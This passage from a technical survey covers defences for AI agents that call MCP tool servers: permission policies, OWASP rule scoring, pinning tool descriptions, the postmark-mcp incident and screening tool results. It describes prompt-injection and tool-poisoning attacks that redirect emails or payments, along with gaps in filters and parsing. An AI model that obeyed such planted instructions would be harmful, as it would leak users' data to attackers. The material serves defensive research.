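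A missing permission may break a legitimate function, while an unnecessary one leaves an opening for an attacker. Bühler and colleagues count 23 missing permissions and 6 unnecessary ones among the 29 disagreements, although the precision (0.94) and recall (0.96) they report would suggest more unnecessary permissions than missing ones. They did not measure how many ordinary tasks the servers could still complete. The delay was less than a millisecond per operation once a server was running.

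In security tests, AgentBound stopped malicious servers from reading files or contacting addresses outside their permissions. It did not stop SQL injection against a server that needed its database. It also did not stop a poisoned tool description from redirecting cryptocurrency transfers, because the transfers used a permitted connection.

Permissions can also be specific to a single task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model reads the user's request before the agent has seen any outside content, and writes rules about tool names and arguments. If the request is to summarise some emails, for example, the rules can leave out the tool for sending mail. Ordinary code then checks every call and refuses any that no rule allows. The agent receives an explanation of the refusal and can carry on with the task.

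A fixed policy may turn out too narrow once the agent learns more, so the model can propose a new one. The new policy takes effect without approval only if a solver program proves that it allows no call the old policy refused. In the tests, 6% of updates were broader than the old policy and needed approval.

| Benchmark and agent model | Attack success rate without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
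| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Agent Security Bench, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

These are large reductions, though all of the models are more than a year old. The main tests automatically approved every broader policy to simulate a careless user, so the solver's guarantee had no effect. The low rates mostly show that planted text seldom fooled the model writing the policies. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, keeping the first policy gave an attack success rate of 2.5%, and having a careful person review every policy reduced it to zero. Attacks aimed at the policy-writing model raised the rate only slightly.

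Shi and colleagues report that benign utility held steady or fell marginally, depending on the agent's model. On AgentDojo, they always allowed non-sensitive read-only tools. This probably helped utility, but the results therefore provide little evidence about restricting what an agent reads. They also excluded two attacks that steer the agent towards one legitimate hotel over another, because such attacks need no permissions beyond those the task requires.

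### Official guidance on agent identity

The most detailed official advice is the joint guidance that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May. It recommends a separate cryptographic identity for each agent and a trusted registry that the organisation regularly compares with the agents actually running. Credentials should expire when the job is complete, and a central policy decision point should check every request. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Even with these controls, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

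The NSA followed later in May with advice specific to MCP. It recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved. Where feasible, the log should include a cryptographic hash of the result, which lets an investigator check later whether a stored copy has changed.

NIST is at an earlier stage, and its February draft, by Booth and colleagues, is a request for comments that sets no requirements. The draft lists standards that NIST might build on, including OAuth, OpenID Connect for user logins, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. NIST also asks how to define least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to handle authority that a user delegates. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of a November conference talk on NIST's next steps (Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing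 Standards for Agent Identity*).

### Permitted calls with a forbidden result

Checking both the agent's and the user's permissions stops some confused-deputy attacks. The insider who had an agent delete the firewall logs would have failed if the system had also checked whether the insider was allowed to delete them.

Prompt injection gets around this check because the attacker isn't a party to the call. Suppose someone opens a ticket in a customer's name and plants text telling the assistant to mail that customer's order history to a new address. The Cedar policy above would allow every call, because the token correctly names the employee and the assistant, the customer number matches the ticket, and the call rate is low. The log would look normal too, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that such records can delay detection.

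A shop could let its agent send mail only to the customer's address on file, but the agent would then have to refuse a customer who asks for a reply at another address. *MetaPermit* (2026) tries to set the right limit for each request. A model judges whether the user's request justifies the arguments of a call, such as the recipient of a payment, and fixed rules turn that judgement into a decision. The rules are predictable, but a wrong judgement by the model can still lead to a wrong decision.

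Other harms come from a combination of calls. In the GitHub case, the user had permitted both reading private repositories and writing to public ones, and the harm came from doing one after the other. Rules can catch such a sequence if someone has thought of it in advance. *ToolGuardian* (2026) tested 20 scenarios, 8 of which involved several calls. A logic program, a set of simple hand-coded checks and a language model each decided all 20 correctly, though the language model used about 3,300 tokens per decision. The scenarios were few and the researchers designed them together with the rules, so the perfect scores show that the rules work as intended but are weak evidence that they would catch sequences nobody listed.

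An agent whose tool calls only read data can still combine several sources into an answer more sensitive than any one of them. Booth and colleagues ask how a system should determine whether the user may see such an answer, but they do not resolve the question in their draft.

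## Scanning the arguments of outgoing calls for attack patterns

An agent may be allowed to call a tool and still send it an argument that the tool server can't handle safely. In failure (a), the support assistant passes a customer's attack string to `query_orders`, a tool it is allowed to use. The Cedar rule that ties each lookup to the customer on the open ticket would happen to refuse this call, but few arguments have a known correct value to compare against. For other arguments, a checkpoint can scan for signs of an attack, as a web application firewall does.

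### Flaws in tool servers

An attack string does harm only if it can exploit a flaw in the tool server. Three kinds of flaw are especially relevant. In command injection, the server runs part of an argument as a command. In path traversal, a file path leads out of the folder the tool is supposed to stay in. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), the server sends a web request to an address the attacker couldn't reach directly, such as an internal company service.

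*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest count so far, based on the source code of 10,121 MCP servers collected between April and July 2025. Its program, which combines conventional code analysis with language models, produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, including 8,669 of injection and 3,067 of SSRF. The study doesn't count path traversal separately. The nearest category is broken access control, with 9,111 reports, which includes tools that can reach too many files.

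The researchers tried to reproduce 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers and succeeded with 124, or 83%. One server can account for many reports, so, as Zha and colleagues warn, these totals don't show what share of servers is vulnerable. They are still better evidence than the figure Kumar and colleagues quote from the security company Equixly, which found command injection in 43% of the servers it tested in early 2025. Kumar and colleagues don't report how many servers Equixly tested.

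The best remedy is to fix the server, but many organisations run tool servers that somebody else wrote. A filter can protect these organisations while they wait for a fix, or if none comes.

### From raw bytes to a decision

A typical scan has six steps:

1. Decode the request, undoing any encoding that could hide a pattern.
2. Parse the JSON body into named fields.
3. Compare the arguments with the tool's input schema and refuse any that don't fit.
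4. Match the text in each field against known attack patterns.
5. Add up points for the matches.
6. Block the request if the total reaches a threshold, or log it and let it through.

Parsing lets the firewall apply different rules to different arguments. Cassar, writing for the web security company Peakhour, shows how the firewall engine Coraza gives each JSON field a name based on its position in the message. The customer number in a call to `query_orders` would have a name like `json.params.arguments.customer_id`.

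Where an argument has a fixed form, the schema check does most of the work. A strict schema for the order lookup could look like this:

```json
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "customer_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^C-[0-9]{4}$"}},
 "required": ["customer_id"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

Without the `^` and `$`, the pattern would accept any text that contains a valid customer number. The last line rejects arguments that the schema doesn't define. This schema stops failure (a) before any scanning for attack patterns. If the schema required only a string, the attack would continue to step 4.

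### Points and paranoia levels

The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) is a free collection of attack patterns that many web application firewalls use. As OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* explains, each matching rule adds points to a request rather than blocking it directly. The points depend on the rule's severity: 5 for critical, 4 for error, 3 for warning and 2 for notice. After all the request rules have run, the firewall blocks the request if it has at least 5 points. It scores the server's reply separately, with a threshold of 4.

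One critical match is therefore enough to block a request, but one warning is not. A typical SQL injection attack scores much higher than 5, often 15 or 20, because more than 50 rules cover SQL injection, whereas a rare attack may match only one rule.

The builder also chooses how many rules to run. OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* describes four levels, each of which includes all the rules of the levels below it:

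| Level | Suited to | False blocks to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any web server | Hardly any |
| 2 | Services with real user data, such as an online shop | Some |
| 3 | Online banking | Many |
| 4 | An organisation's most valuable systems | So many that tuning may take weeks |

Even the level 2 rules suit some agents badly. In version 3.3.9 of the rule set, one of them gives 5 points to any argument containing `!=` or `&&`. Both are common in program code, so a coding agent would trigger this rule constantly.

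A builder can safely test a higher level by running its rules without counting their points. The firewall then logs what the rules match, so the builder can deal with false alarms before the points start to count.

### An attack and a harmless email

Suppose the customer's string in failure (a) is an order number followed by a semicolon and a command to delete records. At level 1, the string matches at least two critical rules in *REQUEST-942-APPLICATION-ATTACK-SQLI.conf*, the SQL injection file of OWASP CRS 3.3.9. Rule 942350 matches a semicolon followed by one of several database commands. Rule 942360 matches, among other things, a value that starts with digits or punctuation and continues with such a command. The request scores at least 10 points, so the firewall blocks it.

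Suppose another customer, a programmer, notices the same string in an error message on the shop's website and reports it in a ticket. The assistant replies with an email that thanks the customer and quotes the string. Rule 942350 matches the quotation in the email's body, but rule 942360 doesn't, because the email starts with a greeting.

| Call | Level-1 SQL rules matched | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
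| `query_orders` with the attack string | 942350 and 942360 | At least 10 | Blocked |
| `send_email` quoting the same string | 942350 | At least 5 | Blocked by mistake |
| `send_email` in failure (c) | None | 0 | Allowed |

The email in failure (c) gets no points because its body is an ordinary order history.

False blocks like the one in the second row also happen on ordinary websites. Microsoft gives the example of a harmless feedback comment that its firewall blocked because it contained "1=1", a common fragment of SQL injection. Part of rule 942230 in the same file matches the word "having" followed by another word and a punctuation mark, because HAVING is a database keyword. As written, the rule would give 5 points to an email that says "sorry you are having trouble."

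The patterns also have gaps. The command list in rule 942350 leaves out `drop`, which deletes a whole table, so the firewall depends on other rules to catch it. The research group Team82 publicised a form of SQL injection that uses the database's JSON functions. OWASP CRS's *A new rule to prevent SQL in JSON* (2023) reports that the existing rules caught the example only at level 2, so the project added a rule at level 1.

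Widening a rule usually causes more false blocks. According to OWASP CRS's *False negatives false positives* (2025), a tester applied four SQL rules to an additional header at level 2, and the firewall then stopped 82% of a set of attacks that had exposed gaps in the rules. The change also blocked some legitimate requests that had previously passed.

Scoring is also limited for agents because every request starts again at zero. About 31% of the reports from Zha and colleagues involve several tools. In one confirmed case, a server had a tool for writing files and another for running commands, with a list of forbidden commands. The two tools together could carry out a forbidden action because the check covered the text of the command but not the file it ran. The researchers confirmed 19 such combinations on the sampled servers. The last call in each combination never caused the harm when they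 tried it alone.

### Reducing false blocks

In the example above, raising the threshold to 10 would let the harmless email through and still stop the attack. But OWASP CRS warns that it would also let through a substantial number of other attacks, because an attack that matches only one critical rule scores at most 5. It recommends a higher threshold only as a temporary measure while a builder deals with false blocks.

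Vendors don't always follow this advice. Cloudflare offers thresholds of 25, 40 and 60 for its version of the rules, and 40 is the default. Its firewall would allow the attack if it produced only the two matches described above. The OWASP CRS project calls thresholds this far above its own default "not a proper implementation". Cloudflare notes that file uploads may trigger a block even at 25. A builder who buys a firewall "with the OWASP rules" should check both the threshold and the paranoia level.

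A better remedy is to switch off particular rules for a particular field. For the support assistant, a builder using the ModSecurity engine could write:

```apache
SecRule REQUEST_HEADERS:Mcp-Name "@streq send_email" \
    "id:1050,phase:1,pass,t:none,nolog,\
    ctl:ruleRemoveTargetByTag=attack-sqli;ARGS:json.params.arguments.body"
```

This exception exempts the body of an email from the SQL injection rules, which still apply to every other argument. On an ordinary website, the builder would usually tie the exception to a page's address. The tools on an MCP server normally all share one address, so the exception has to use the tool's name. It is safe as long as the mail tool doesn't build database commands from the email's text.

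The builder can instead apply the SQL rules only where they are needed. OWASP CRS's *Running CRS rules only on certain parameters* (2017) describes a site owner who did this for a single vulnerable search box, so that users could write about SQL everywhere else. This approach suits tool calls quite well because the builder can often find out which arguments reach a database, although the rule set was designed to cover whole sites.

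False blocks can do harm beyond the lost request. OWASP CRS's *False Positives and Tuning* notes that the firewall usually logs the text that triggered a rule, which may include passwords or payment details. Staff may also start to ignore the alerts or press for the firewall to be removed. An agent may reword a blocked call and try again, so repeated blocks from one agent deserve a separate alert.

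### MCP Guardian

Kumar and colleagues applied these ideas to MCP in April 2025. Their program, MCP Guardian, replaces the tool-calling function with one that first runs the token, rate and pattern checks mentioned earlier. It forwards any call that passes and logs the reply without scanning it.

The security tests of MCP Guardian were simple. The pattern scan blocked a destructive shell command supplied by a user. MCP Guardian also refused calls with a missing or invalid token, and it refused the excess when the researchers made 100 rapid calls to a weather tool with a limit of 5.

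The checks added little delay. On a virtual machine with eight processor cores, the median time for a weather call rose from 25.1 to 28.9 milliseconds, and the 95th percentile from 32.4 to 36.7. An agent's model often takes seconds to generate its next call, so few users would notice the difference.

These tests show that the checks run and refuse the requests they were written for. Kumar and colleagues don't report how many attacks the patterns would miss or how many legitimate calls they would block. They list tool poisoning among the threats to MCP but don't test it. They acknowledge that a better set of rules or a trained classifier would probably catch more attacks and block fewer legitimate calls.

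### Adding a classifier and a language model

*MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage system. The first stage looks for patterns such as SQL injection, shell commands and sensitive file names, and a match ends the process immediately. A classifier trained on examples of attacks then examines whatever is left. Finally, a language model answers "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure", and if the answer is "unsure", the classifier's estimate decides.

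The paper gives each configuration's F1 score, which is high only if a filter catches most attacks and most of the items it blocks are attacks. The miss rates below follow directly from the published figures. The false-block rates can be calculated from the same figures, given a test set of about 430 attacks and 620 harmless items.

| Stages in use | F1 | Miss rate | False-block rate | Average time |
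|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 55.6% | 61.1% | 0.6% | 1.8 ms |
| Classifier | 95.1% | 6.5% | 2.3% | 55 ms |
| Patterns and classifier | 95.0% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 49 ms |
| All three, with GPT-4o-mini | 95.4% | 0.5% | 6.4% | 506 ms |

The patterns alone missed most of the attacks, partly because Xing and colleagues tuned them to match only clear cases. They did this because the later stages can catch an attack that the patterns miss but can't undo a false block. Six of the pattern detectors, tested separately on the kind of attack each was designed for, caught 98.6% on average, so a vendor could make a weak filter look excellent by reporting only this sort of test.

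Most of the improvement comes from the classifier. Adding the other two stages barely changes the F1 score but shifts the errors from missed attacks to false blocks. Both versions made 42 errors: the classifier alone had 28 missed attacks and 14 false blocks, while the full system had 2 missed attacks and 40 false blocks. The full system is therefore better only if a missed attack does more harm than a false block.

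The full system's performance also depends on the language model it uses. Its F1 score averaged 89.1% across eight models, but with Llama 2 13B, one of the weaker ones, it blocked about 42% of the harmless items. All eight models are now old, and a current one would probably do better.

None of these figures comes from live tool calls. Xing and colleagues put their attack samples into tool descriptions, and the harmless items were all real tool descriptions. The test therefore included nothing like a harmless email that quotes a database command, so the false-block rate for real arguments could be much higher. The classifier's training examples came from the same collection as the test items, which probably made the test easier.

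*Governed MCP*, the kernel-level gateway described earlier, was tested on actual calls, but only 101 of them, and the system's author labelled them. The gateway first checks the schema, the agent's trust level and its call rate, then runs a pattern filter. Next, a small language model reads the call, and the gateway compares the model's scores for the answers "Safe" and "Dangerous". Finally, the gateway applies a set of fixed policy rules.

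| Configuration | Dangerous calls caught, out of 37 | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 30 | 0.789 |
| Without the pattern filter | 31 | 0.805 |
| Without the model check | 10 | 0.357 |
| Without either | 9 | 0.327 |

Without the model check, the gateway let through 27 of the 37 dangerous calls. The gateway caught one more dangerous call without the pattern filter than with it, a difference too small to mean much. On a separate test set, the filter alone caught roughly 13 of 50 adversarial requests.

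With all its layers enabled, the gateway also blocked 9 of the 64 harmless calls. The published scores imply that it blocked 9 in every configuration, even the one with neither the patterns nor the model. The fixed rules, which caught only 9 dangerous calls, probably caused all of these false blocks.

The model check can still produce false blocks. The paper also tests it alone on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes safe questions worded to sound dangerous. The check flagged between 52% and 86% of the safe questions, depending on the model. These are questions for a chatbot, so the rate for tool calls may differ, but the result suggests a small model could also wrongly flag the email with the quoted command.

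The model check took 358 milliseconds per call with the default model, compared with about 11 microseconds for all the other layers and the log combined. Because the gateway checks one call at a time, it can handle only about 2.8 calls a second. Patterns are still useful for refusing obvious attacks quickly, even if they add little to the overall detection rate.

### When the filter and the server read the same bytes differently

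All of these filters depend on the tool server reading a message the same way the checkpoint does. The two readings differ when the header and the body name different tools, as described earlier, and they can also differ on the body alone.

JSON has ambiguities of this kind. For example, the standard doesn't specify how a program should handle an object that contains the same field twice, so one program may use the first value and another the last. The checkpoint and the tool server often come from different suppliers and use different parsing software.

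Researchers have studied this problem mostly on ordinary websites. In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Kallus and Bratus (2025) looked for differences between how firewalls and web applications parse requests. More than 90% of the websites they studied accepted two encodings for form data interchangeably, so an attacker could choose whichever one the firewall handled worse. The figure doesn't carry over to tool servers, because MCP messages use JSON instead of these form encodings. It still shows that web software readily accepts formats its owners may not expect.

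A checkpoint for MCP can be much stricter than a firewall for a general website. It can accept only JSON and refuse messages with repeated fields or invalid characters. It can then replace the original message with a new one built from the fields it has parsed, so that the server receives only what the checkpoint has parsed. OWASP CRS likewise allows only content types that the firewall can parse. It warns that an exception for another type can lead to a "complete WAF bypass" if the builder doesn't also switch on the right parser.

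Even this doesn't cover decoding that happens inside the tool. A file-upload tool may take file contents in Base64, which hides any attack pattern until the tool decodes them. To scan the file, the checkpoint needs a rule for that tool that decodes the same argument in the same way.

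## Vetting tool descriptions and detecting later changes

A scan of outgoing arguments starts only after the model has written a call, but a poisoned tool description can influence the model as soon as the client connects to the server. Suppose the shop adds a second server for currency conversion, and the description of `convert_currency` includes a false rule about where order emails must go. Even if the support assistant never converts any currency, it may follow the rule and change the recipient the next time it calls `send_email`.

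Trail of Bits, in *We built the security layer MCP always needed*, calls this "line jumping" because the text reaches the model before the user can approve or refuse any call. It therefore argues that the best place for a check is between the server's descriptions and the model's context.

### How often models follow a poisoned description

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow instructions planted in tool descriptions, using 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. The researchers wrote 1,348 test cases with the help of language models. Each case pairs an ordinary user request with one extra tool whose description contains the planted instruction. The researchers put that description in the model's prompt beside the server's real tools and recorded which call the model proposed. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used a legitimate tool to do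 what the planted text asked.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| o1-mini | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 58.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 5.1% |

The average over all 20 model settings was 36.5%. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so rates for current models may differ.

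Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable. They have good evidence that reasoning increases vulnerability, since it raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at each of the four Qwen3 sizes they tested. Their evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is weaker, because the 14B model resisted attacks better than the 8B model, and the 235B model better than the 32B model.

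The most successful kind of attack changed an argument, such as the recipient of an email, without changing which tool the model chose. It worked 46.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% and 26.7% for two kinds that steered the model to a different tool. A call altered this way looks just like failure (c), with a permitted tool, a normal format and the wrong recipient.

The models rarely refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the planted text.

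The success of an attack placed in a tool description depends heavily on its wording. When Wang and colleagues took attack texts from InjecAgent, a benchmark for instructions planted in tool results, and moved them into descriptions, the success rate on Qwen3-8B with reasoning fell from 41.8% to 0.1%. They suggest that an effective description must specify when its rule applies and give a plausible reason for it. A builder who tests description checks with attacks borrowed from tool results could therefore get very misleading results.

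### Approve once, then compare

Trail of Bits released a beta of mcp-context-protector in July 2025. It is a local wrapper that works with any MCP client or server. It handles a new server like this:

1. The wrapper blocks all the server's tools and passes none of its descriptions to the client.
2. The user opens a separate command-line program and reads the server's general instructions, the tool descriptions and the parameter descriptions. The program makes hidden terminal control characters visible, and the user can ask a scanning model for an opinion.
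3. If the user approves, the wrapper saves the approved configuration in a local database and makes the tools available.
4. On later connections, the wrapper compares the server's current configuration with the saved one.
5. If a tool is new, or its description or parameters have changed, the wrapper withholds that tool until the user approves it. If the server's general instructions have changed, it blocks the whole server.

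Security engineers call this trust on first use, or pinning. A builder can do the same thing at a gateway with a fingerprint, a short code computed from the full text of a tool's definition:

```python
import hashlib, json

def fingerprint(tool):
    text = json.dumps(tool, sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()

def tools_to_show(tool_list, approved):
    return [t for t in tool_list
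            if approved.get(t["name"]) == fingerprint(t)]
```

Here `approved` holds the fingerprints a reviewer has accepted for one server. Any change to the wording produces a different fingerprint, and the gateway drops the tool from the list before the list reaches the model. The gateway must also refuse calls to a dropped tool, since its name may still be in the model's context. It should keep the approved text as well as the fingerprint, so that a reviewer can see what changed.

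The comparison should run on every tool list the server sends, since a server can change its list while an agent is working. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested live servers for such changes by requesting the tool list twice, with a 30-second wait or a tool call in between. Its program ignored changes the server had announced, which makes sense when looking for suspicious servers. A gateway should check announced changes too, because an attacker can poison a description in an announced change just as easily as in an unannounced one.

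The approval should also cover the server's host or, for a local server, the command that launches it. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) studied 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry that had published more than one version, and found that 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but the registry cannot distinguish a migration from a takeover. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 flaw in which coding agents kept accepting an approved configuration after someone had changed the command in it.

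Another design, the Extended Tool Definition Interface, has the publisher sign each definition. Trail of Bits says this could be a more lasting solution, but it requires changes from both client and server developers. A signature also proves only who wrote the description, and the publisher may be the attacker.

### Pinning and scanning make different mistakes

Pinning detects every change to a tool description's text but doesn't assess whether the change is harmful. It will withhold a tool because someone corrected a spelling mistake, and it will keep accepting a description that was already poisoned when the user approved it. Scanning is meant to assess what the text means, so it can catch a poisoned description on the first day, but it can also miss poisoned descriptions and flag harmless ones.

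King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, tested Cisco's mcp-scanner on recorded agent sessions with tampered versions of real MCP servers, using only its pattern rules and not its optional language model. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the 731 sessions in which an attack took effect and 16.3% of the 1,140 others, so its alerts barely helped distinguish the two groups. Some of the other sessions involved a tampered server whose attack never took effect, so not all of the 16.3% were mistakes.

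The scanner missed some attacks because its patterns matched phrases from published examples, and King and colleagues had worded their descriptions differently. A language model could probably catch many of these. But 52 of the 82 malicious modifications changed only the server's code and left the tool list identical, so no scan of the tool list could have found them.

If a tool's code is available, a scanner can also check whether it matches the tool's description. Zha and colleagues ran mcp-scanner in a mode that does this on their sample of servers. It produced two reports, both false alarms.

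Model-based scanning has done much better on some test sets. The full MCP-Guard system, described earlier, missed only 0.5% of the attacks placed in tool descriptions and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the harmless ones. Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on how common poisoned descriptions are. Kraishan searched the code of 14,353 registry servers for overt tool poisoning and found none, though the search patterns would miss disguised instructions. Padilla flagged 47 of 414 live servers, but used a broader definition and rules whose accuracy nobody has measured.

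If one description in a thousand were poisoned, a scanner with MCP-Guard's error rates would raise about 64 false alarms for each poisoned description it caught. It would still help a reviewer decide which descriptions to read most carefully, but a builder who let it reject tools automatically would lose many legitimate ones.

### The work of approving changes

Pinning relies on a person to judge what is safe, so its effectiveness depends on that person's attention. Trail of Bits warns that users whose servers change often may stop reading what they approve, or stop using the wrapper. It recommends that organisations with such servers have security engineers review changes centrally.

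Nobody seems to have measured how often a pin would flag a change. The closest figure, from Kraishan, is that 36.4% of servers with several versions changed their registry description at least once. That figure covers summaries of whole servers, because the registry doesn't record tool descriptions. Among servers that changed anything they advertised, at least half first did so within a day of publication, so a review at installation can quickly go out of date.

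*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed an MCP registry for 89 days, recommends tying each approval to the exact content approved and periodically rechecking every server. Rechecking only the servers that have changed before would miss too many changes on the others. According to *MCP-38* (2026), current clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes, so builders can't rely on the client to catch these changes.

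### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it described as the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The package, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. Its developer copied the code from Postmark's official server and published it under the same name on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Postmark's *Security Alert* says the company had not published its own server there.

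Koi counted 15 clean versions before version 1.0.16, which added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September. According to Koi, nothing else changed. The agent still called the same tool with the same arguments and received the same confirmation.

| Step | Would it have fired on version 1.0.16? | Reason |
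|---|---|---|
| Scan the description | No | It described an ordinary email tool |
| Have a person approve it | Only if the reviewer checked the publisher | The text itself was harmless |
| Compare the fingerprint | No | The update left the tool's interface unchanged |
| Withhold the changed tool | No | This step depends on the comparison |

A checkpoint that scans arguments would have missed it too, because the server added the hidden recipient after receiving the call. Pinning the package version would have helped, because a pin keeps the old code until someone approves an update. The reviewer would then have had to compare the code of the two versions, but a new recipient on every email would be fairly easy to notice. A pin would not have protected anyone who first installed version 1.0.16.

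The scale of the incident is uncertain. Koi, which sells a product that detects such changes, estimated that about 300 organisations were affected by guessing that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) gives 15 September as the date of the first upload. If that is right, the package was clean for only two days, which conflicts with Koi's description of a tool that had earned its users' trust over time. A rule that delays the installation of any package less than a few weeks old might then have been enough, since a public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared on 26 September.

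### Servers that turn later

Version pins don't work for a remote server, whose operator can change the code without publishing a new package. They also don't help if the approved code already contains a delayed attack.

The TrustShiftProbe benchmark simulates a server that returns honest results for a set number of calls and then starts to alter them, while its tool descriptions and schemas stay the same. Rostamzadeh and colleagues wrote 360 tasks covering nine kinds of alteration in four areas, including financial analysis and code repositories. An attack succeeds if the agent adopts the false result in its final answer. Sessions in which the agent never received an altered result don't count.

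The attacks succeeded 69.5% of the time on average across six models, from 60.2% for GPT-5 to 74.1% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the newer models in the test, was at 70.9%. The average hides a large difference between kinds of attack:

| What the server does after turning | Attack success rate, by model |
|---|---|
| Withholds the data | 94% to 100% |
| Returns real data about the wrong company, place or repository | 80% to 95% |
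| Reverses the meaning of a result | 68% to 100% |
| Tries to get the agent to reveal local secrets | 5% to 11% |

A model can hardly give the right answer if the server withholds the data, so the first row inflates the average. The wrong-data attacks are more worrying, because a plausible result carries no obvious sign that it is wrong.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues attribute the high rates to trust built up during the honest phase. Their results don't establish this, because they leave testing attacks that start at different points to future work. An agent might accept the same false data on the first call.

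The paper also says that existing scanners and gateways can't stop these attacks, but it bases this on how the products work and did not test any of them. The argument is sound for pinning and for scanners that read only the tool list, because the tool list never changes. Gateways that enforce access rules would also allow the results, since the server stays within its permissions. The argument is less certain for products that monitor live traffic, because some of them might detect an empty or inconsistent result.

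Rostamzadeh and colleagues tested one defence, their own SHIELD. It records what a server's results normally look like and blocks later ones that depart from the pattern, for example because a field has disappeared or a number is far outside its usual range. SHIELD reduced the average attack success rate to 42.7%. It worked best on financial and browser tasks and made little difference for code repositories, where the rate fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%. It also flagged 7.7% of legitimate results. If those errors were independent, about 80% of twenty-call tasks would have at least one false block.

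### Checking behaviour as well as text

A checkpoint can also detect changes in a tool's behaviour after approval. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a trusted tool's responses to a set of test calls at approval. It later repeats a secret random selection of those calls and refuses the tool if its responses differ too much from the recorded ones. The test calls have to be read-only or run in an isolated copy of the system, because they execute the tool.

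In a trial with 16 agent tasks, altered servers fed wrong values into 15 tasks without the check and 9 with it. The check used up to 512 test calls per tool. The remaining wrong values all came from two tools whose altered behaviour no test call triggered. The agent's measured task success was 100% in every condition, so an operator monitoring only task completion would not have noticed the problem.

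Chen and colleagues also repeated the same test calls to 59 real tools over eleven weeks, with the package versions pinned. Seven tools changed their responses, and none of the changes appeared malicious. Three were weather tools with updated content. Three others changed their error messages after a reinstallation, because the pinned package allowed a range of versions for one of its dependencies. A builder should therefore pin dependencies too, and expect some harmless tools to fail a behavioural check.

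Such a check would not have caught postmark-mcp, because the tool's response was the same whether or not it had sent the extra copy.

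## Screening tool results for planted instructions

In failure (c), the tool server isn't malicious and its tool description is accurate. The harmful text is in a customer's ticket and reaches the model in the result of `read_ticket`. Vetting the server wouldn't catch it, but a checkpoint can examine the result before the client adds it to the model's context.

Tickets are hard to screen because they are supposed to contain requests. A customer who writes "please check my order and reply to my work address" is giving an instruction that the assistant should probably follow. The planted text in (c) is also a request for an order lookup and an email, and the main difference is that the orders belong to somebody else.

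### Four ways to screen a result

Pattern rules search the result for phrases from known attacks, such as those telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. They are fast and need little compute but, as Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) note in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, they miss new attacks, just as they do when scanning arguments.

A trained classifier is a small model that scores a text by how closely it resembles the attacks in its training data. If the score passes a threshold, the checkpoint can flag the result, withhold it or cut out the suspicious passage. A classifier can catch wordings that nobody listed, but it usually scores the result without access to the user's request.

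A general-purpose language model can instead edit the result. In *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the model checks whether a result contains planted instructions and, if so, copies them out. Ordinary code then finds and deletes the matching text, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation because the model's copy may not be exact. In the Sanitizer, from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025), the model rewrites the whole result, leaving out the suspect text. The model also receives the user's request so that it can judge what belongs.

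With parsing, the system decides before the call which pieces of data the task needs and what form they should take. It then passes on only those pieces of the result, whether or not the rest looks suspicious.

A model that edits or parses tool results has to read the planted text, so the text may mislead it too. A builder should give that model no tools, so that a successful attack can only make it pass on a bad result.

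### Classifiers that stop legitimate work

Several research groups have tested a free classifier that the company ProtectAI published in 2024. The table shows its effect on attack success and benign utility.

| Benchmark and agent model | Attack success, no filter | With classifier | Benign utility, no filter | With classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 57.69% | 7.95% | 83.02% | 41.49% |
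| AgentDojo, Qwen3-32B | 29.82% | 6.32% | 83.51% | 37.11% |
| τ-bench, GPT-4o | 56.09% | 0% | 51.73% | 6.90% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 51.07% | 1.43% | 46.67% | 1.67% |
| AgentDyn, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5.36% | 0% | 70.00% | 0% |

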